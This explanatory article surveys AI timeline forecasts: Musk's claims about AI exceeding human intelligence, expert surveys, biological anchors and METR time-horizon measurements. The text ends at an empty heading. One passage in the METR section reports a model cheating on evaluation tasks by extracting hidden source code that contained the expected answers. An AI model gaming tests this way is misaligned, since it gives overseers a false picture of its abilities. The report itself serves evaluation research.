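# When AI might outperform humans at most intellectual tasks, and Musk's prediction that human intelligence will become a tiny share of the total

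## What has Musk predicted, and what would count as outperforming humans?

Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters have long tried to estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do most of what people do with their minds. A forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability is called a timeline, and current timelines range from next year to the second half of the century. Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, has one of the shorter ones. He also predicts that human intelligence will become a tiny share of the world's total.

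Musk made this prediction most fully in a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a cofounder of the payments company Stripe. Ma (2026), writing in Fortune, dates the interview to 5 February 2026. Patel asked why a dangerous AI would not follow people to Mars. Musk replied that the vast majority of future intelligence would be AI in any case, and asked, "How many petawatts of intelligence will be silicon versus biological?" A little later, in the transcript that Patel published, Musk said he thought AI would exceed the sum of all human intelligence "maybe in five or six years", which means 2031 or 2032. If that continued, he said, human intelligence would "at some point" make up less than 1% of the total.

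Musk gave a date for the first of those events but not the second, and he hedged both, with "I think maybe" in one place and "if current trends continue" in another. He also counted intelligence in petawatts (a petawatt is a million billion watts), which is an odd unit for it because watts measure the rate at which something uses energy. Counting this way amounts to assuming that a machine's share of thinking follows from its share of the power supply. People disagree about whether intelligence can be added up this way, or at all.

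### Three claims that often travel together

Musk's interviews, and the news reports about them, mix three predictions:

- **The outperformance claim:** AI does any intellectual task better than any single person.
- **The sum claim:** all AI together exceeds all people together.
- **The share claim:** humans hold only a tiny part of the total, with 1% as the usual threshold.

AI could outperform every human and still have less total intelligence than humanity. Suppose a system beats the best human at everything but needs so much hardware that the world can run only a thousand copies. If each copy counts as a thousand people, all the copies together equal a million people, about 1/8,000 of the living population of eight billion.

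The sum claim also doesn't imply the share claim. The human share is the human total divided by the combined human and machine total, all measured the same way. When the two totals are equal, the human share is 50%. If machines reached twice the human total and then stalled for lack of chips or electricity, the human share would still be a third. A share below 1% requires a machine total more than 99 times the human one, so machine intelligence would still have to grow a great deal after the date Musk gave for it to pass the human total.

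A human share below 1% does imply that machine intelligence has passed the human total, but not that AI outperforms humans. Counted in equivalent workers, a trillion running copies of an AI exactly as capable as an average office worker would outnumber humanity 125 to 1 and reduce the human share to 0.8%. The best human mathematicians, surgeons and novelists would still be better than any of those copies.

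Musk sometimes makes the two claims separately. In September 2026 he said that AI would surpass people in all fields by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest, according to the Russian news report *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026). That is several years before the date he gives for AI exceeding the sum of human intelligence. At other times he combines the claims. On 23 July 2026 he told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years. "So there really won't be anything that AI can't do better than humans", he continued, "apart from being human perhaps" (*Elon Musk on AI*, transcript, 2026). The second claim does not follow from the first, as the example of the trillion office workers shows.

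The title of Ingham (2026), *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*, omits "the sum of" before "human intelligence". A reader could therefore think the forecast is that a machine will be smarter than one person, which is a much lower bar than AI exceeding the combined intelligence of eight billion people.

### Where the share claim comes from

The idea is older than the current AI boom. In August 2014 Musk tweeted that he hoped people were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. The tweet suggests that humans might turn out to be a preliminary stage, but it gives no figure for their share of total intelligence. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* takes its theme from this remark.

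On Joe Rogan's podcast in September 2018, Musk repeated the boot loader comparison and added a claim about proportions. He said that the percentage of intelligence that is not human was increasing, and that "eventually we will represent a very small percentage of intelligence", according to The Singju Post's full transcript. He gave no figure or year. Most coverage of the episode was about the marijuana Musk smoked during it, but TimesLIVE's *Don't blame the dagga* singled out the quoted sentence at the time as a possible summary of his whole argument about AI.

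In May 2024, Musk told the annual conference of the Milken Institute, an American think tank, that the percentage of intelligence that is biological "grows smaller with each passing month" and would eventually be "less than 1 per cent". According to a report carried by Nordot, he did not seem to have a time in mind. He suggested that the remaining biological intelligence could serve as a backstop or buffer. This was almost two years before his interview with Patel. Musk has given dates for a separate prediction, that AI will surpass all humans combined. In March 2024 he posted on X that this would probably happen by 2029. In January 2026 he said on the podcast *Moonshots* that AI would surpass "the intelligence of all humans combined" by 2030, as Fortune reported. A month later, he told Patel it would take five or six years.

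The most striking phrase attached to the claim, "microscopic minority", came from Peter Diamandis, the host of *Moonshots*. Musk spoke with him by video link on 11 March 2026 at a technology conference called the Abundance Summit. Diamandis suggested that people would be outnumbered in a "very short time" and would then dwindle by stages to "a microscopic minority of intelligence on this planet". Musk answered "Yes", and added, "Not even on this planet, but in the solar system". The machine transcript, StationLM's *Elon Musk* (2026), labels the speakers only by letter, but Wallstreetcn's *Elon Musk's latest interview* (2026) names them and gives the date. Phillips, in *Elon Musk Says AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence*, presented "microscopic minority" as Musk's own words, then quoted Diamandis saying them one paragraph later. Some accounts also wrongly place the exchange in April. The misattribution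 does not reverse Musk's meaning, since he agreed with the phrase. It matters more for the timing, because "very short time" was also Diamandis's wording and Musk gave no date of his own for the microscopic stage.

His reasons have changed along with his wording. In 2018 and 2024 he argued from a trend, saying that machine intelligence was growing while human intelligence hardly was, so the human share would keep shrinking. By 2026 his argument was about energy. Musk told Patel that Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's output, so machines in space could draw on vastly more power than anything on the ground. In June he wrote on X that a millionth of the Sun's power, used for AI, would yield "much more than a million times the intelligence of all of humanity" (Business Today, 2026).

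The multipliers in these remarks are imprecise. Musk told Patel that a millionth of the Sun's output is roughly 100,000 times the world's present electricity use, give or take a factor of ten; he told Diamandis it was a million times. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts and the world uses electricity at an average rate of about 3.5 × 10¹² watts, so the correct multiple is nearer 100 million. Correcting the error strengthens his case, because it means the human share could become even smaller. The Sun's output limits how small that share could become, but we can't infer from it when, or whether, anyone will build the machines.

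Musk gave the latest version of his prediction on a Tablet magazine podcast on 1 December 2026. In the Chinese translation, Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he expects digital intelligence to exceed biological intelligence by perhaps millions of times or more, and says that even trillions of humans could not keep up. If the machine total were a million times the human one, people would have about 0.0001% of all intelligence, ten thousand times less than the 1% he spoke of in February. "The share claim" therefore covers predictions of very different strength, and evidence for the 1% version may give little support to the others. Musk also concludes from it that humans would not stay in charge.

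### What "outperform" can mean

Musk has not set a test for "better than humans in all fields". People who collect forecasts have to set one, because forecasters who agree about how AI will progress can still give different dates if they have different machines in mind. These tests mostly rely on four terms.

Large surveys of AI researchers include questions about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also include questions about *full automation of labour* (FAOL), which is reached when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents have treated the two differently, even though an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Both concern what is feasible, so a country could reach FAOL and still employ millions of people because of law, habit or a preference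 for human company.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is the looser and more popular term. It usually means AI that matches or beats skilled people across most intellectual work, but companies and forecasters define it differently, so a predicted date for AGI means little without the definition used. *Superintelligence* means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks.

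An AI might do all desk work as well as a skilled professional but have no usable hands. It could draft contracts, audit accounts and design the plumbing for a new building, but it couldn't fit a pipe. It would be AGI by the usual definition, but it wouldn't be HLMI, because fitting a pipe is a task, or FAOL, because plumbing is an occupation. A forecaster who expects such a system in 2028 and thinks robots will need another twenty years could answer "2028" or "2048", depending on the question.

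The terms also differ in how they treat cost. A machine could be far better than any human at everything, including plumbing, but cost more to run than the wages of the people it would replace.

| Term | Desk-work AI that equals skilled staff but cannot fit a pipe | Machine far better than anyone at everything, but dearer than human labour |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Yes | Yes |
| Superintelligence | No, it only equals skilled staff | Yes |
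| HLMI | No, some tasks remain | No, it fails on cost |
| FAOL | No, some occupations remain | No, it fails on cost |

Musk's "anything that AI can't do better than humans" is closest to HLMI without the cost condition. His claim about total intelligence matches none of the four definitions, because they all compare machines with individual people or with the workers in a given job.

### How to read a date

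A timeline is better stated as probabilities by year than as a single year, because nobody knows the date to within a year and a single year leaves out how unsure the forecaster is. For example, someone might put the chance of HLMI at 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 80% by 2080. That person's median forecast is 2045, the year at which the probability reaches 50%.

The forecaster in the example thinks HLMI is as likely to arrive before 2045 as after it or never, and sees a one-in-ten chance of its arriving by 2030. This is different from predicting that HLMI will arrive in 2045. One chance in ten is a lot for an event of this size, and a government that planned only for 2045 would be ignoring part of the forecast. A single outcome rarely settles who was right, because a forecast like this gives some chance to many dates. If HLMI arrived in 2030, the forecaster would be surprised, but that wouldn't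 prove the forecast wrong.

"Median" can also mean the middle answer of a group. If five people name 2029, 2031, 2045, 2070 and 2100, the group median is 2045, although only one of them named a year near it. The average would be 2055. Surveys tend to report the median because a few extreme answers cannot move it far, and because an answer of "never" can be counted as later than any year. But the median hides disagreement, since a median of 2045 could come from a group that all agrees or from one whose answers range from 2030 to 2100.

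Musk gives his dates as point guesses, without probabilities. "Roughly five years is my guess", he told The Economist. He has used a percentage elsewhere, telling Diamandis that the future was "probably 80% likely" to be great. His five-year guess could mean even odds by 2031 or something close to certainty, which would be much easier to prove wrong.

Musk's dates are years away on any reading, while many expert medians are decades away. Part of the gap comes from different questions, since surveys do not cover when machines will exceed the combined intelligence of all humans. But "better than people in all fields by 2028" is close to what the surveys mean by HLMI, and there the two sides do disagree about what will happen. They disagree less than the dates alone suggest, because a researcher whose median is in the 2040s may still give Musk's date a one in ten chance. The dispute is then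 over whether that probability is far too low.

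## When do surveyed experts expect AI to outperform humans?

Pollsters have asked AI researchers this question for more than fifty years. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would reach the intelligence of an adult human. 1% chose ten years, and a quarter chose more than fifty. In 2006, 123 people at an anniversary conference at Dartmouth College, where the field began in 1956, voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. 41% said in more than fifty years, and another 41% said never. Müller and Bostrom (2016) recount both polls in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* and report one of their own, which produced much earlier dates.

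Between November 2012 and May 2013, the two philosophers wrote to 549 people in four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. They asked each person for the years by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They defined HLMI as machine intelligence that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical ...". Later surveys used the same term but required machines to match humans at every task, so their dates are not directly comparable.

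The 170 people who replied gave median answers of 2022, 2040 and 2075. The median year for the 50% chance was 2040 among participants at the AGI conferences, 2048 at the philosophers' conference, and 2050 in the other two groups. The usual summary, "2040 to 2050", comes from this spread. The combined median fell at the early end partly because 72 of the 170 replies came from the AGI conferences, whose participants believed the field should work directly towards general AI.

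Nearly two thirds of the people from the AGI conferences answered, compared with a tenth of those from the Greek association. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, refused to take part in what he called "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom worried that other sceptics had stayed away, so they pressed 28 people who had not replied, and three then answered. Their estimates gave no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but three answers are far too few to settle the question.

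### The surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has since run three larger surveys with nearly the same questions each time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the latest two. In October 2023 the group emailed everyone it could reach who had published the year before at any of six leading AI venues, and offered $50 for a completed survey. About 18,500 addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15%) responded.

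Grace and her colleagues asked half of the respondents in how many years there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. They asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers (a gamma distribution, which statisticians often use for waiting times) and then averaged all the curves. They kept answers of "never" in the average by treating them as a date 100 million years away.

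The published date is the year when this average probability reaches 50%. If one researcher gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2047, a second gives it 50% and a third 10%, the average for 2047 is 50%. The published date can differ slightly from the date the middle researcher names.

| Year in which the average probability reaches 50% | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
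| FAOL (every occupation) | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave, on average, a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027. Musk expects AI to surpass people in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028, so the researchers gave his date roughly a one-in-ten chance. They gave full automation of labor (FAOL) a 10% chance by 2037.

The paper came out in a journal in October 2025, but the respondents answered the survey less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, still treated it as the most recent large survey of experts.

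### Why two similar questions gave dates 69 years apart

The 2023 respondents put FAOL 69 years after HLMI, and the gap was also more than sixty years in the two earlier surveys. This is surprising because an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that reach HLMI should also reach FAOL, or come very close.

The wording of the questions rules out the explanation that firms and laws would take decades to catch up with the technology. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as a forecast that requires "economic deployment" as well as capability, but both questions carried the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Both also told respondents to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Some people may have ignored the instruction, but the gap would be just as puzzling if everyone had followed it.

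Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause of the gap, but they point to two differences in how they asked. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Also, before answering the FAOL question, respondents had forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a specific job that is hard to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general.

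Psychologists call this a framing effect, where the form of a question changes the answer even though the facts stay the same. The two ways of asking about dates produced another. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. The versions were assigned at random, so the two groups cannot have differed much in what they believed.

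Anchoring, the tendency to give estimates close to a number one has just seen, may explain part of this, since a form that lists 10, 20 and 40 years suggests a timescale. The effect can be very strong with unfamiliar quantities. In an earlier study that Grace and her colleagues cite, college graduates estimated the risk of AI causing human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question included example odds of rare events.

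Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. Most of the rest probably had no settled date and worked one out from whatever the question brought to mind, so neither 2047 nor 2116 can stand alone as what AI researchers believe. Answers to another question give some reason to prefer 2047. Grace and her colleagues asked respondents how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Extending those rates forward gave a median of 19 more years, or about 2042, which is close to the HLMI answer and decades before the FAOL one. But this estimate covers only single areas of AI, and an area such as image recognition could reach human level long before machines could do everything.

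### What the 2026 panel expects

Newer answers come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, has surveyed every month since 2025. According to the institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists. The panel also includes members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests).

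*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. A footnote to the post instead describes the target as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work, so readers may not all have the same system in mind.

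The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. The institute then asked when AGI would arrive, assuming it does, and the median answer was 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The experts' answers imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Their 50% estimate for that date assumes that AGI arrives this century, which they give an 80% chance, and 80% times 50% is 40%. The probabilities for their other two dates convert in the same way.

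| Year | Chance of AGI by then, if it comes before 2100 | Overall chance of AGI by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

For the overall chance to be 50%, the figure in the middle column must be 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. Since 62.5% is halfway between 50% and 75%, the date is halfway between 2050 and 2065, or about 2057, if the figure rises in a straight line. For superforecasters, the same multiplication gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2047.

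These conversions are approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three panelists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 40%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it does come, at 80%, 30% and 50% respectively. Multiplying the medians, 80% and 50%, gives 40%. But the panelists' own overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 76%, 24% and 20%, so the true median is 24%. With other numbers, multiplying the medians would give too low a figure. An exact figure would require multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median.

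Nobody can look up in 2050 whether AGI exists, so the institute asked whether, and when, more than half of its panelists would agree that it does. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks that colleagues will argue about it for five more years should answer 2045. In the panel's first wave, the institute asked what share of panelists would later judge AI progress to have been slow, moderate or rapid, and at first reported the answers as the probability of each. But someone might be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The institute revised its report after readers pointed this out, according to comments under *Introducing LEAP*. The spring 2026 question does ask for a probability, but it is the probability that most panelists will agree AGI exists.

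The panel's next two waves covered other subjects. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* is about catastrophes and cybercrime, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* is about possible benefits. The spring answers therefore appear to be the panel's latest on AGI.

### Groups that expect it around 2030

Some other groups give dates that are decades earlier. In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a meeting on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or its whole future) answered the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. The survey defined AGI as a system that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and nobody gave a date after 2045.

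Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from the public into a community estimate. Around the middle of 2026, its median forecast was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the first "general" one, with more than 1,800 forecasters on each question. To be weakly general, a single system must pass for human in a text conversation (a Turing test), solve common-sense language puzzles, do well at school-leaving mathematics, and explore all of an old Atari game. The general system must pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, assemble a model car from instructions, and score highly on exam and programming questions. Neither test requires a machine to do a person's job, so a system could pass either one and still fall well short of HLMI.

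| Who answered, and when | What the machine must do | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers and philosophers, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Non-physical work, better than nine in ten professionals | About 2057 |
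| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | More than 90% of all 2025 roles, better and more cheaply | 2033 |
| Metaculus forecasters, mid-2026 | Turing test, model car, exams and programming | 2030 |

Definitions explain some of these differences, most clearly the low bar on Metaculus, but they explain much less of the 24-year gap between the safety leaders and the expert panel. The two groups answered within three months of each other, so they had seen nearly the same AI systems. The safety leaders also had to account for physical work, which the panel did not, and several said this made their dates later, one of them by one to three years. The panel's definition is stricter in other ways, since it covers every non-physical occupation and requires most panelists to agree. But those conditions seem unlikely to add about 25 years, so most of the gap probably comes from differences between the two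 groups of respondents.

The groups also disagree about what would happen next. Metaculus forecasters expect a superintelligence about 28 months after the first weakly general AI. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 expected a slower transition, even starting from the far more capable HLMI. They gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. A decade earlier, Müller and Bostrom found 10% and 75% for a similar question.

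### Who chooses to answer

A poll of AI safety leaders will tend to find early dates, whether or not those dates are right, because someone who thinks AGI is sixty years away has little reason to make a career of protecting people from it. Commenters on the survey made this point, and one guessed that the people invited represented only about 30% of thinking on the subject. The same doubt applies to other groups with early dates. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a median best guess of 2032 for AGI among its respondents. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who filled in a 2025 forecasting survey had a median of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project is known for a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years, so people who take its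 surveys are likely to be interested in that possibility already.

AI researchers are a selected group too, since people who believe in a field's prospects are more likely to enter it and stay. Grace and her colleagues tried to limit further selection by describing the survey only vaguely in the invitation, so that strong views about AI's future would not determine who opened it. They found that most groups responded at similar rates, which is good evidence against a large bias but can't rule out that the 85% who did not answer think differently. In all three surveys, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America, so the average also depends partly on how many of each take part.

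Knowing how to build AI is different from knowing when it will reach a given level, however a survey chooses its respondents. Superforecasters are skilled at prediction, but they earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well at predicting progress in 2025 as those who expected it later. Over a longer period, Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated the pace of progress, superforecasters by more.

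### Whether the direction of change is more reliable than the dates

Sarma and colleagues make a more modest case for surveys. They accept that the dates depend heavily on definitions and wording, but argue that the shared shift towards earlier dates across surveys, forecasting sites and mathematical models is still informative.

If a question's wording pushed answers twenty years too late in 2022, it should have done much the same in 2023, so the error should cancel out when we compare the two surveys. Between them, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 48 years earlier. Even the fixed-years version of the HLMI question, which tends to produce later dates, gave a shorter wait in 2023 (34 years) than both versions combined gave in 2022 (37 years). The 2023 survey covered four more venues,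 but respondents from the original two had very similar views to the rest, so the new venues do not explain the change.

The expert panel offers a cleaner test because the same people answered the same question twice, so a change in who took part cannot explain any shift. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 7 is the technology of a decade, 8 that of a century and 9 that of a millennium. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These increases are modest, and they concern AI's impact, not the date of AGI.

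Forecasts have sometimes moved later. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date barely changed and the FAOL date moved 28 years later. In the newer surveys, researchers gave later dates for 15 of the 18 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, that they had forecast in 2016. Metaculus's median date for weakly general AI was at one point January 2026, about 25 years earlier than its median in early 2020, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. It has since moved more than a year and a half later.

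The methods are also less independent than they look, because AI researchers, superforecasters and Metaculus users read the same news about the same models, and many read each other's forecasts. If they all overreacted to ChatGPT, their forecasts would all have moved in the same direction. Knowing the direction also does not tell us how much further the dates need to move. A 13-year shift in little more than a year is good evidence that researchers were impressed by what they saw, but it also means that at least one of the two dates was wrong by many years.

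## How do forecasters get a date from trends in AI progress?

Instead of asking people for a date, some forecasters calculate one from measurements. They pick a quantity that rises as AI improves, estimate how fast it is growing, and decide what level it has to reach. If the quantity doubles at a steady rate, the wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings left:

wait = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present level)

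Forecasters can get a date by multiplying the number of doublings a quantity needs to reach a target by the time each doubling takes. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the target divided by the current value. For example, a quantity that is now 10 and doubles every six months needs three doublings, or 18 months, to reach 80. The forecaster chooses the quantity, the growth rate and the target, and each choice can move the date by years, even though the calculation looks more objective than a survey.

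### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train such a system, so Cotra looked to biology for reference points, or anchors.

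One anchor is the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up and learns. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, it performs about 10²⁴ in a billion seconds (about 32 years). Another anchor is the computation all nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, which Cotra estimated at about 10⁴¹ operations. She weighted six anchors by how plausible she found each one, which gave her a probability distribution for the amount of computation needed.

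She then projected three trends: computation getting cheaper, algorithms needing fewer operations for the same result, and developers spending more. The forecast date is the year when the largest training run anyone would pay for becomes large enough.

As a simplified example with round numbers, suppose training takes 10³³ operations with the algorithms of 2020, and a dollar buys 10¹⁷ operations. Training then costs 10¹⁶ dollars, more than a hundred times the yearly output of the world economy. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, and better algorithms halve the amount needed at the same pace, the cost halves every 15 months. To reach $100 billion, it must fall by a factor of 100,000. That takes about 17 halvings, or 21 years, which gives a date of 2041. With a requirement of 10³⁶ operations the date is 2053, and with the evolution anchor it is 2074.

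Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had somewhat lowered her bar for what counts as transformative. In a published discussion in 2023, her median for AI that could do 99% of the remote jobs of the time was 13 years away, or about 2036.

The biological anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so they never narrowed the answer much. Developers have since trained many models with more than 10²⁴ operations and none has been transformative, so the brain-lifetime figure is too low if we take it literally. Cotra had given that anchor little weight. Her approach has held up better than her date. Sarma and colleagues report that models based on computation now put their central estimates in the 2030s, but they complain that no independent researchers have validated the influential ones.

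Cotra now works at METR, a Berkeley research nonprofit that tests AI systems, and her recent writing relies on direct evidence of what AI can do. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying the shell script among four files, takes a person about three seconds, while speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes about eight hours.

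The researchers timed skilled professionals doing the tasks. They set each task's length at the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow attempt cannot distort much. For 21 tasks, the researchers used their own estimates instead. They then ran each AI about eight times on every task and scored each run as a success or a failure.

AI systems succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. The researchers therefore fitted a falling curve to each system's results:

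chance of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero. When *t* equals *h* the bracket is zero, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the factor is five, an AI with a 50% horizon of two hours would complete 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour ones.

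The two hours in a two-hour horizon is how long the task would take a person, not how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An AI's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, so it isn't 50% on each one. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of similar length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

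### The trend and the latest readings

The 50% horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons and found that the horizons doubled every 207 days, or about seven months. They calculated that AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

Growth has since been faster. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error, but their trend was steeper. The post *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year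 before 2024. It also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a large share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly.

In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people 3 hours 6 minutes. By then, METR's tasks were nearly too short to measure the best models. When it added Mythos Preview, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people that long.

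A month later, the scoring also became unreliable. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Metavert lists three horizons for the model: about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, equal to about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. METR did not consider any of the three robust.

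METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present new evidence on the abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still growing exponentially.

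### Which errors matter

The growth rate is better established than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

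An error of that size matters little for a forecast. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or five months at the recent pace. Even a tenfold error would move the date by only 13 months if it affected every model equally.

The growth rate and the target matter much more. Suppose the target is an 80% horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours. The May 2026 reading was 3.1 hours, so the horizon would have to double about 9.3 times. That would take until mid-2029 if each doubling took four months, or until late 2031 at the original seven months. Raising the target to three working years would move the mid-2029 date back by about six months.

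All these dates assume that future doublings will be no harder than past ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that past doublings were not equally hard. The two Berkeley statisticians estimated each task's difficulty from which AI systems could do it, and compared that with how long the task took people. Difficulty barely rose from 2-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks, then climbed again. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. For longer tasks, difficulty could level off again or rise steeply.

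Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but their analysis suggests that whether growth looks exponential depends on the choice of units. They scored each AI's underlying ability, and after rescaling, the scores almost matched METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale. Ability measured this way has risen at a roughly steady rate, while the matching task length has grown exponentially. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way temperature does, where each degree Celsius is the same step. If Lewis is right, a straight line on a chart is a weak reason to expect the trend to continue, though its continuing may still be the best guess available.

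### The uplift model

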